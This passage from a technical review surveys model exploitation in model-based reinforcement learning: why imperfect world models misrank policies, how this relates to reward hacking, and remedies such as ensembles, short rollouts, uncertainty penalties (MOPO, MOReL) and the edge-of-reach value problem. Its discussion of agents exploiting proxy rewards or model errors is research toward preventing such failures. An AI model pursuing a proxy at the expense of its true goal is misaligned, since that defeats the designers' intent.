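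### The link to reward hacking

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Reward hacking occurs when pursuing a stand-in for the true goal makes a system do worse on the true goal. In the paper's example, a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. The robot therefore earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the two clean rooms. Rewarding it for both the attic and the bedroom would make such a reversal impossible. Skalse and colleagues proved that on rich sets of policies, a stand-in reward can rule out every reversal only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

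The proof of the 2022 theorem does not carry over to faulty world models. It relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of the rewards, but the value depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way. The gradient argument requires only that the value vary smoothly with the policy, so it covers both faulty rewards and faulty world models, and the 2022 theorem follows as a corollary.

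Every case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking, but the reverse is not true. Given any misranked pair, one can keep the true dynamics and write a reward function that misranks the pair in the same way, by rewarding whatever π′ does more often than π. To see why the reverse fails, suppose a machine has two buttons, and the true reward is for pressing red while the stand-in reward is for pressing blue. The stand-in misranks "always red" and "always blue", but no error about the machine's next state could misrank them, because the reward for these two policies doesn't depend on the state.

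### The safe horizon

A reversal of 0.01 may not matter to anyone. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a pair only if the true values differ by more than ε in one direction and the predicted values by more than ε in the other. For that to happen, the model must be wrong by more than ε about at least one of the two policies. Lobel and Parr's limit on the error thus rules out such pairs whenever it is no greater than ε. Solving for the horizon gives the longest one at which the guarantee holds:

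H = ( (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2

With a tolerance of 1, the value of a single step's maximum reward, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A tenfold improvement in accuracy then lengthens the safe horizon by only about a factor of three. The picture changes if the designer tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible return, so that the tolerance grows with the horizon. The same limit then gives H = 1 + 1/(9δ), and the safe horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy:

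| Worst error per step (δ) | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of a tenth of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and a given model may do much better. The paper includes a small test with three states and a horizon of 10, comparing policies that differ in a single setting. One model had a worst error δ of 0.81, which allowed reversals of up to 8.8, but its largest reversal was 0.66. Another had a smaller δ of 0.64, which allowed reversals of up to 8.5, and its largest was 4.4. The model with the smaller δ was more exploitable, so δ is a poor guide to how two particular models compare.

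It is an especially poor guide for machines that move predictably. If the real cart always stops at one spot and the model always predicts a spot a millimetre away, the two distributions don't overlap and δ is 1. The safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps, the same as for a model that puts the cart on the other side of the warehouse. One badly modelled state that the cart never enters has the same effect.

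### A misranked pair is not yet a bad plan

The theorem proves that the set contains a misranked pair. A planner picks only the policy the model ranks highest, and the misranked pair may be far below it. Skalse and colleagues say the same about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that are excellent in reality but score poorly on the proxy reward. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes would have to solve climate change, and a search is unlikely to find such a policy.

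Extending the theorem to near-optimal policies adds less than it seems to, because if two policies are both within 0.01 of the best true return, choosing the worse one lowers the true return by at most 0.01.

A model that can't be exploited isn't necessarily useful. If it gives every policy the same value, it can't misrank any pair, but a planner using it can only guess. At its lowest temperature, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model came close to this.

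The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, while the image-based models in the search experiments represent states as continuous numbers. Even if the theorem extends to these models, it would apply equally to DINO-WM on Wall and on PushT, though search turned half the solved problems into failures on Wall and none on PushT. The theorem supports the view that exploitation is the default only in the sense that some opportunity for it nearly always exists. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a planner finds that opportunity and how much harm this does.

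### Choosing from a finite list

Many planners choose from a finite list of candidates, and the theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues found that a finite set always has some stand-in reward that ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair, because it only creates or breaks ties. The 2026 paper corrects this result for a degenerate case. The result may have little practical value. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog summary of the work, Skalse explains that it depends on changing the true reward so slightly that the stand-in is almost the same on the policies in question.

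World models have no such general guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample with two states and three policies, one that earns the reward at every step, one that never earns it and one in between. The guarantee requires a model that ranks the policies differently from reality without reversing any pair, but here every possible transition model ranks them correctly. Exploitation is impossible in this case, so the counterexample is not evidence that finite policy sets are dangerous.

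The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies allow a model's ranking to differ from the true one without reversing any pair, and suggests that a simple answer is unlikely. For a particular list of candidates, the model is guaranteed to rank them all correctly if the true values of every two candidates differ by more than twice the model's largest error in value. A planner that compares thousands of nearly identical plans, as the cross-entropy method does in its last iterations, is very far from meeting this condition.

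## The case that exploitation can be contained

Nearly every world model provably misranks some pair of policies, but the proof does not show that a planner will ever act on the error. The error does harm only if the planner's search can reach it, the planner's scoring rewards it, and the agent relies on it for long enough to matter. Engineers can intervene at each of these points. On this view, exploitation is like overfitting in the rest of machine learning, in that standard precautions keep it small but never quite eliminate it. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ensemble of models combined with short rollouts is "sufficient to prevent model exploitation", based on tests with simulated walking and running robots.

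### Models that carry their own uncertainty

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, blamed the problem on false confidence. Many different curves fit a handful of measurements. If a learning algorithm keeps only one of them, its predictions beyond the data are essentially arbitrary but look as certain as the rest.

PILCO accounts for all the functions that plausibly fit its data. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a bell curve instead of a single number. The bell curve is narrow near the data and wide far from them. PILCO carries this spread from each step of a rollout to the next and scores a policy by its expected cost over the whole spread. A policy that reaches the target under only one of the plausible functions therefore scores poorly.

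Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart that had to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it. PILCO learned the task from 17.5 seconds of experience, less than a tenth of what any earlier method had needed when starting from scratch. In simulation, a version that kept the average prediction but discarded the uncertainty failed to learn. In later simulations, the full system succeeded in about 95% of runs and the version without uncertainty in none.

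PILCO favors uncertain predictions when they are far from the target and avoids them when they are close. Its cost function levels off far from the target, so a wide spread of predicted states, which has some chance of landing near the target, has a lower expected cost there than a narrow one. The policy then heads into poorly known states, and the next trial supplies data about them.

PILCO treats model error as independent noise at each step, but a wrong model tends to be wrong in the same direction each time, so PILCO can underestimate how far a rollout will drift. PILCO's Gaussian processes also become very slow as data accumulate, so researchers looked for ways to get similar uncertainty estimates from neural networks.

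### Ensembles

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained several networks on the same data, varying only their starting weights and the order of the examples. Such networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are scarce.

ME-TRPO picks one of its networks at random to predict each step of a rollout, so a policy that exploits an error in only one network soon fails. After every five updates, it tests the new policy in each network separately, and it keeps training the policy while more than 70% of them predict an improvement. If the share stays below that, the agent runs the policy in the real environment, adds the results to the data and retrains the networks.

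When Kurutach and colleagues used a single network to model a simulated swimmer, the predicted return rose during each round of optimisation while the real return fell. Performance improved as the ensemble grew from 5 to 10 to 20 networks, and their method matched leading model-free methods (those that learn without a world model) with about a hundredth of the real data. The results also depended on how they combined the networks. When they used the mean or median prediction, performance on the half-cheetah still declined late in training. An average of five networks is itself one fixed model, with errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

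In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) combined an ensemble of five networks with the cross-entropy method in a system called PETS. Each network predicts a bell curve. The width of the curve reflects randomness in the environment, while disagreement between networks reflects lack of data. PETS tries each candidate plan in 20 parallel rollouts spread over the networks and ranks the plans by average return. On the half-cheetah task, it needed 8 times fewer real steps than one leading model-free method and 125 times fewer than another. A single network without the bell curve did worst of the neural models they compared.

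### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO, the method Janner and colleagues proposed, limits how far errors can compound. It runs the model for only a few steps at a time, starting from states the agent has actually visited. In the earlier cart example, the error is 5.5 centimetres after five steps, compared with more than two metres after fifty. Short rollouts can still train a policy for a long task because the learning algorithm also estimates the return from each state onwards, which accounts for the steps the model doesn't simulate.

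Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with five other methods on standard 1,000-step tasks, running each method five times. After 300,000 real steps on the four-legged "ant", MBPO performed as well as soft actor-critic, a strong model-free method, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but single-step rollouts provided much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful.

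A direct test for exploitation compared a trained hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment. The returns were highly correlated. Across the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. This is strong evidence for the whole method, which includes an ensemble and a steady supply of new data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of short rollouts.

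The theoretical support was weaker. Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' first formula for the worst-case error implies that the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. They could justify using it only after measuring how fast the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the data. The error grew more slowly than in the worst case, and more slowly still when the model had more training data.

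### Fresh data and replanning

An agent corrects its model's overestimates if it acts on them and learns from the results. Suppose the warehouse cart's model predicts normal braking on a polished floor. The cart races across the floor and slides into a shelf. After retraining on the log of that slide, the model no longer predicts normal braking there, and the planner moves on to exploiting another error. Because the planner favors plans that the model overrates, carrying them out shows where the model needs data.

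Kurutach and colleagues found a sign that some exploitation is useful for this reason. In one test, they stopped each round of optimisation based on the policy's real performance, which a learner would not normally know. This did worse than the 70% rule because it was so cautious that the policies explored too little, and the model learned less from the data they gathered. The drawback of learning from mistakes is that they can cause real damage, in this case to a shelf.

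Replanning limits the damage from any one plan. PETS replans after every action, so an error in the tenth predicted step matters only if it changes the first action. But replanning updates the agent's information about where it is and doesn't correct the model. If the model always overestimates how well the brakes work, each new plan will put off braking a little longer, until the cart can no longer stop in time. That may be why replanning helped so little on the Cube task that Tian and colleagues studied.

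### Restricting the plans

Another remedy is to restrict the choice of plans without changing the model. Arumugam and colleagues require a policy to act at random part of the time, which works much like the noise in the Doom experiment. If one action in ten is random, a trick that needs ten exact actions in a row succeeds about 35% of the time, and one that needs thirty succeeds about 4% of the time. A plan that stays well clear of the shelves loses little under the same rule, but passing through a narrow gap becomes as hard as any trick. Boney and colleagues instead trained a second network on recorded behaviour and used it to penalise plans unlike that behaviour. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check penalises plans whose actions don't fit the predicted motion.

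### Charging for uncertainty

Sometimes the agent can't gather new data and has to learn from a fixed log, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built on MBPO by subtracting a charge for uncertainty from every predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r is the reward for action a in state s, u estimates the model's error there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its true return, so maximising the penalised return maximises a lower bound on the true return.

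Write V(π) for the true return of a policy π, Ṽ(π) for its charged return in the model, and U(π) for the total uncertainty it meets there. If π̂ is the policy with the highest charged return, then for any other policy π:

V(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π) ≥ V(π) − 2λU(π)

The first step holds because the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, and the second because the planner chose π̂ for its high penalized return. The third holds because the model can underestimate the return of π by at most λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). If π is the policy that produced the log, U(π) should be small because the model was trained on that policy's behaviour, so π̂ should be at least about as good as π.

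Nobody can compute a u that meets this condition for a neural network. MOPO instead trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a bell curve, and uses the width of the widest curve as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat λ as a setting to tune.

To see the effect of penalizing uncertainty, suppose the cart's slow approach to the dock takes 50 steps and its fast approach takes 25. The rewards are the same as before: +10 for docking, −0.1 per step and −50 for hitting a shelf. The uncertainty is 0.02 per step in familiar conditions and 0.2 per step at full speed on the polished floor, where the fast approach spends 20 of its 25 steps.

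| Approach | Predicted return | Total uncertainty | Score with λ = 1 | True return if the floor grips | True return if the cart slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fast | 7.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 7.5 | −52.5 |

The planner picks the fast approach without the penalty and the slow one when λ is above about 0.8. The penalty prevents a crash if the floor is slippery, but if the floor grips, the cart gives up 2.5 on every trip. The log never shows this loss because the cart never tries the fast approach.

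With these rewards, caution is better on average if the chance of a slide is more than about 4%. But λ and u don't reflect that calculation, so the penalty would be the same if sliding only wasted a few seconds.

### What the penalty achieved

Yu and colleagues ran MOPO six times on each of 12 data sets from D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. They compared it with MBPO, which they trained on the same recordings without a penalty. MOPO had the higher average score on 11 of the 12 data sets.

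They also tested MOPO on two tasks that the recorded behaviour didn't cover. In the first, MOPO had to teach a half-cheetah to jump while running, using recordings of it learning to run. MOPO scored 4,017, against 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded attempt. In the second, MOPO had to teach an ant to run at an angle of 30 degrees, using recordings in which it was rewarded for running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, against 14 for MBPO. The penalty let the policy go somewhat beyond its data, but not far. At 60 degrees MOPO did worse than the best recorded attempt, and at 90 degrees its score was negative.

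For most of the D4RL data sets, Yu and colleagues tried several combinations of λ and rollout length and reported the best final performance. An engineer with only logged data couldn't choose them this way. The temperature in the Doom experiment had the same drawback.

### Ending the rollout where models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradual penalty with a hard stop. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit. The cart's fast approach would end at its first step onto the polished floor, whereas MOPO would let the cart cross a short uncertain stretch if the extra reward outweighed the penalty. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls *MOReL* the canonical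 method of its type.

Kidambi and colleagues compared planning with the stopping rule to planning in a learned model without any safeguard. Without a safeguard, planning often did as well as the best model-free methods at first, but on three of the four simulated bodies its real performance could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With the stopping rule, performance rose almost steadily. The return in the cautious model followed the real return and never substantially exceeded it, even late in training. This is more direct evidence that exploitation can be contained than a high final score, because it shows that the gap between the two returns stayed small as the search continued.

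The rule can't make up for poor data. When Kidambi and colleagues used recordings of a random policy instead of a partly trained one, the final return fell to between 27% and 65% of its former value, depending on the body. They also proved that if the data omit states that the best policy visits, every offline method must fall short of that policy in the worst case.

The D4RL scores show how much the choice of safeguard matters. A score of 0 is the level of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. Imitation here means copying the recorded actions without any model:

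| Data set | Imitation | MBPO without a penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 25 | 24 | 37 | 64 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert recordings | 36 | 10 | 63 | 53 |
| Hopper, recordings from the course of training | 12 | 50 | 68 | 94 |
| Hopper, medium and expert recordings | 112 | 56 | 24 | 109 |

In the last row, the recordings included expert behaviour, and copying them would have worked better than MOPO or MBPO. Adding the penalty cut MBPO's average score by more than half. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the data contain expert behaviour. MOReL, which is also cautious, scored 109 on the same task, so caution itself is not the cause.

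According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), engineers can combine MOPO's penalty and MOReL's stopping rule in a single framework. Higher scores don't prove that these safeguards work by blocking model error, though, because some offline methods of this kind fail even with a perfect model.

### Repairing the model from human judgements

Penalties and stopping rules keep the planner away from places where the model is inaccurate. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this gives up much of what makes a model useful, and they propose correcting the model instead. Their method, RENEW, is for cases where new recordings are too costly or dangerous to collect but an ordinary person could spot an impossible prediction.

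The person compares two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one. It's important that the question is about realism. Asked which rollout does the task better, a person might choose the one in which the agent takes a shortcut through a wall. If ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to rollouts A and B, training assumes:

probability that the person picks A = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

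Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices more probable, generally by raising the probability of the realistic rollout relative to the other. To avoid wasting questions, RENEW tends to start rollouts from states where ensemble members disagree.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained maze models on 500 recorded steps per network, then used 1,600 comparisons to repair them. In the smallest maze, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 83.8% to 96.5%, compared with 89.7% when the starting states were chosen uniformly at random. In the largest maze, it raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for uniform sampling. RENEW also improved the model of the puzzle game Sokoban, which uniform sampling made worse.

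Each comparison carries little information, however. Training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match what 1,000 recorded steps achieved. A program that knew the true rules answered the comparisons in that test, whereas people would make mistakes. The repair experiments also measured only prediction error and uncertainty, so they don't show how much better a planner would do in the repaired model.

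### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

MOReL and RENEW take disagreement between networks as a sign of error. The main objection is that networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Suppose each of five networks makes an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two networks' errors is ρ. As ρ rises, the typical spread between the networks, √(1 − ρ), shrinks, while the typical error of their average, √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/5), grows.

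| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Spread between networks | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

As the networks' errors become more alike, their disagreement shrinks while the error it should warn of grows. At a correlation of 0.9, adding networks hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave an error of 0.95. A penalty for disagreement can also steer the planner towards these shared errors, because they combine a high predicted return with a small penalty.

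The faulty labels in the Wall task would cause this type of error, because every network trained on them would learn the same wrong distances. MOPO's measure is the width of the predicted bell curve, but Chua and colleagues warn that this width can take arbitrary values far from the training data, so a network may predict a narrow curve for a situation it has never encountered.

Defenders of these methods can reply that an uncertainty estimate can be useful without being perfect. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing their estimate with the model's actual error, which they could calculate because the real environment was a simulator. On the jumping task, MOPO scored 3,819 with the actual error, slightly below the 4,017 it reached with the estimate. On a second data set, using the actual error improved the return by 9%, but MOPO did equally well on average with no penalty, so that comparison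 is weak evidence about the quality of the estimate.

The maze experiments give indirect evidence that disagreement tracks error. If it didn't, RENEW's choice of questions would have worked no better than uniform questioning. In the smallest maze, RENEW left 3.5% of moves wrong, while uniform questioning left 10.3%. The gap was smaller in the largest maze, where RENEW left 5.1% wrong and uniform questioning left 6.8%.

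Disagreement between the networks therefore helps find errors caused by a lack of data, at least in simulated bodies and small mazes. It is a poor way to find errors the networks learn from the data. The networks agree on those errors, so RENEW would seldom query them. Trying the planner's preferred plans in the real environment would expose many of them, since a planner tends to choose plans whose value is overestimated, whether or not the networks share the overestimate.

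## The case that model error is blamed for other faults

MOPO's uncertainty penalty raised scores on most of the D4RL data sets. Yu and colleagues credited it with keeping policies away from the model's errors, but it might also have been suppressing a fault elsewhere in the learning algorithm. Because the benchmark environments are programs, researchers can check this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. If model error was the only problem, the algorithm should then succeed without the penalty.

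Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and performance collapsed on most of the data sets.

### Failure with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues tested MOBILE, a successor to MOPO that also penalises disagreement within an ensemble. A perfect model leaves nothing to disagree about, so the penalty is zero. MOPO's penalty would vanish too, leaving the procedure the two methods share, which trains a policy on rollouts of a few steps that start from logged states. The D4RL scores changed as follows:

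| Simulated body | Recordings | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 75 | 72 |
| Half-cheetah | From the course of training | 72 | 72 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium and expert | 108 | 85 |
| Hopper | Medium | 107 | 17 |
| Hopper | From the course of training | 104 | 72 |
| Hopper | Medium and expert | 113 | 6 |
| Walker | Medium | 88 | 7 |
| Walker | From the course of training | 90 | 8 |
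| Walker | Medium and expert | 115 | 8 |

The swap removes both the model's errors and the penalty. The collapse therefore shows that the shared procedure has a second fault, but it does not show that model error was harmless in the original runs.

### Values that training never corrects

When a rollout stops after, say, five steps, the algorithm relies on an estimate of the return from there onwards, as MBPO does. It learns such estimates, called values, from single steps. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate for s towards r + γ × (its estimate for s′). Sims and colleagues explain how short rollouts break this process:

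1. Some states lie exactly five steps from the nearest logged state. A rollout can end in one of them but can never pass through it.
2. Such a state appears in the training data only as s′. The algorithm uses its value to correct other values but never corrects the value itself.
3. The policy learns to prefer actions with high estimated values, so it heads for the states of this kind whose values happen to be too high.
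4. Their inflated values raise the estimates for all the states that lead to them.

Sims and colleagues call this the edge-of-reach problem. If the warehouse cart's log covers only the aisles, a rollout might end just inside the loading bay. A network that happens to assign that spot a value of +40 will keep sending the cart there, because no rollout continues far enough to show what happens next.

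The values can then grow without limit, because one network produces all of them and raising some tends to raise others. Suppose that whenever training adds 1 to the values near the log, the untrained value at the edge rises by 1.1. With γ = 0.99, an error at the edge shrinks to about 0.951 of its size over the five steps back. Each round of training multiplies the error by 0.951 × 1.1, or about 1.046, and 500 rounds multiply it by about six billion.

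Sims and colleagues saw value estimates pass 10 billion in runs with a learned model and no penalty. If the policy had been exploiting the model, it should have collected imaginary rewards of about 100 million per step. But the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. On one walker data set, both averaged 3.96 per step, which could justify a value of about 400. This is the best evidence that the model did not cause the value estimates to explode, because it concerns the learned model itself rather than its replacement.

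They also reproduced the collapse in a toy world where a point moves around a plane and the model is exact. They cut rollouts to 10 steps in a 30-step task. The policy improved at first, then drifted towards states at the edge of reach, and eventually ignored the reward altogether. Supplying the correct values for only those states, 0.4% of the states sampled in training, solved the problem completely.

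Nobody knows the correct values outside a toy world, so Sims and colleagues propose a practical remedy, RAVL, which trains at least ten value networks and uses their lowest estimate. The estimates differ most for states whose values have never been corrected, so taking the minimum lowers those values most. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine data sets. With learned models, it roughly matched the best existing methods without penalizing model uncertainty.

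Sims and colleagues argue that penalties for model uncertainty help even if the fault lies in the values, because both problems are worst far from the data, so a penalty aimed at one also reduces the other. They found that MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.49 on three data sets. Correlations of that size make the explanation plausible, but the penalty may also have limited the harm from model error, as intended. Sims and colleagues treat model error as a separate problem that matters less on these benchmarks because the learned models are already accurate over short rollouts. On a harder benchmark that uses camera images, they kept the uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

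The optimizer's curse applies here too, because the policy still favors whatever the algorithm overestimates. But the error is in the value estimates, so a better world model would not remove it.

### Planning for hundreds of steps

If short rollouts cause the trouble, longer ones should reduce it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with NEUBAY, a method that has no penalty for uncertainty. NEUBAY trains 100 networks, treats each as a possible version of the world, and optimizes a policy for average return across them. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during an episode which version fits its observations.

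Ni and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a two-armed slot machine. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. The networks' predictions agree about that arm and differ widely about the other, so a large enough penalty on disagreement makes the agent pull the first arm forever. A NEUBAY agent instead tries the unknown arm briefly and then settles on the better one. If it spends ten of its 100 pulls on this test, it wins about 90 times when the unknown arm pays out 90% of the time and about 46 times when that arm pays out 10% of the time. The cautious agent wins about 50 times in either case. Testing the arm risks a small loss for a chance at a large gain, but only because the agent can recover from a bad pull and has many pulls left.

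Without a penalty, something else has to stop the values from exploding. After a rollout of H steps, the estimated value of the starting state is the sum of H predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in that last value adds 95 to the estimate after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512. In the runaway example above, rollouts of 64 steps would multiply the error by about 0.58 per round, so it would shrink toward zero.

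Longer rollouts also give the model's errors more time to compound. NEUBAY limits these errors by normalising the activations inside each network, which keeps predictions from becoming absurdly large. It also ends a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logged data. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task.

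Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with conservative methods on 33 data sets:

| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80 | 84 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 65 | 73 |
| Adroit (handling objects) | 6 | 21 | 28 |
| AntMaze (finding a way through a maze) | 6 | 29 | 65 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 data sets, though only three of those leads were statistically significant. It scored about the same as the conservative methods on the first benchmark and far below them on the mazes. Consistent with the slot machine example, it did relatively well where the recorded behaviour was poor. It did worst where the recordings were decent but covered few situations. Ni and colleagues tuned two of its settings for each data set in the true environment, much as Yu and colleagues did for MOPO.

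Their most telling experiment varied the level of disagreement at which a rollout ended. Cutting at the highest level in the log gave an average D4RL score of 80, compared with 45 at the 99th percentile and 23 at the 90th. If model error were the main danger, stricter cuts should have helped, because they keep the policy closer to where the model predicts well. Instead, the value estimates rose far above the returns the policies achieved.

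### A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

Another explanation is the training objective. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out that engineers train a world model to predict the next state well on average over its data, while a planner needs the model to rank plans correctly. They call this difference objective mismatch.

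Suppose one model of the warehouse cart is accurate to a millimetre, except on the polished floor by the dock, where it is off by a metre. If that floor accounts for 1% of the log, the average error is about 1 centimetre. A second model misplaces the cart by 5 centimetres everywhere, always in the same direction. The second model's average error in testing is about five times larger, but a planner using it is more likely to choose the right way to approach the dock.

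Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a pole-balancing cart and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, and planned with each. They correlated the reward each model earned with its likelihood, the probability it assigned to the next states in a data set. For the cart, the correlation was 0.59 on recordings of expert behaviour but −0.06 on data spread over all possible states. For the half-cheetah, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.46. They also searched for small changes to the last layer of one working cart model that would ruin the planning. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. Because they searched for a bad model, the experiment shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

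*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2022) notes that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or never visit the many states where a poor model is wrong. The first case is model exploitation, so objective mismatch helps explain why exploitation persists as models become more accurate. But objective mismatch also includes cases where a model misranks two plans even though the planner has not searched hard for its mistakes, and searching less would not help with those.

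Lambert and colleagues suggest giving more weight in training to data near a good path. This helped with small data sets, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the true return. This objective penalises predicted steps that a second network can distinguish from real ones. They found that applying this penalty to the policy made performance worse on harder control tasks with fresh data.

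### Telling the causes apart

Those who see exploitation as the main problem can point out that NEUBAY still relies on a safeguard. It ends rollouts where the ensemble disagrees, much as MOReL does, and shrinking the ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered its average D4RL score from 80 to 66. Adding a mild penalty also raised its score on one hopper data set from 54 to 106. Sims and colleagues list MOReL among the methods that would fail, but they found the collapse with short rollouts. Ni and colleagues note that MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps, so that finding may not apply to it.

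A second reply is that these results concern offline learning with value estimates. The cross-entropy planner that Tian and colleagues ran on Wall has no value network. It scores the predicted end of each plan directly, and correcting the model's training labels removed most of its adversarial plans. That correction comes close to substituting the true dynamics, so most of the blame falls on the model. Lutter and colleagues did substitute the true dynamics, for direct search. The clearest case of harm from model error is their humanoid, the only task on which planning with learned models failed outright.

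Many planners, however, combine search with value estimates. TD-MPC2, a leading example, searches a few steps ahead and adds a learned value for everything beyond. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that TD-MPC2 overestimated returns by 15% on a simple hopper task and by 2,159% on a running humanoid with 61 controls. The values are estimated for a learned policy, but the planner chooses the actions, so the agent seldom visits the states where the policy's values are wrong, and new data don't correct them. Keeping the policy close to the planner's past actions improved performance, especially on the humanoid. The fault can therefore occur outside offline learning, but only when the planner uses a value estimate.

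Substituting the true dynamics has also given mixed results when agents can collect new data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that MBPO learned nothing on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. Soft actor-critic, the model-free method inside MBPO, made progress on all six. With a perfect model, MBPO made progress on some of the tasks where it had learned nothing. But on four of the six tasks tested with a perfect model, it still didn't consistently learn faster than soft actor-critic. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, studied methods that use rollouts only to improve value estimates, and found that a perfect model helped only slightly. They left out methods like MBPO because they thought it obvious that a perfect model would help those.

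Even when the true dynamics do cure a failure, exploitation may not have been the cause. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced MBPO's failure on a humanoid standing task partly to a model that predicted rewards close to zero when the real ones were clearly positive. The network learned states and rewards together, and the difference in their scales left the rewards with too little influence on training. Putting both on the same scale and predicting the next state directly, instead of the change in state, let MBPO beat soft actor-critic on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. The model was at fault, but it underestimated the reward for good behaviour, whereas exploitation relies on a model that overestimates reward.

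A diagnosis therefore needs two measurements, one with the true dynamics and one of the direction of the original error:

| Result with the true dynamics | Return predicted by the learned model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The failure disappears | Well above the true return | Model exploitation |
| The failure disappears | At or below the true return | Another kind of model error |
| The failure remains | Either | Value estimates, the search or the training procedure |

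The predicted return in the middle column has to come from the model's rewards alone, because an inflated value estimate would look like exploitation. A result in the last row doesn't rule out exploitation, since a system can have both faults. The test requires an exact copy of the environment, which researchers have for a simulated hopper but not for a physical robot.

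## How robots trained in simulation fare in reality

Since at least the mid-1990s, roboticists have checked a simulator by running the best behaviour found in it on a physical robot. This makes robotics the longest-running test of whether strategies found in a simulator work outside it. Most of these simulators are physics programs that engineers wrote by hand, and their errors come from simplification. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists perfectly rigid parts, crude models of contact and friction, and batteries that never run down.

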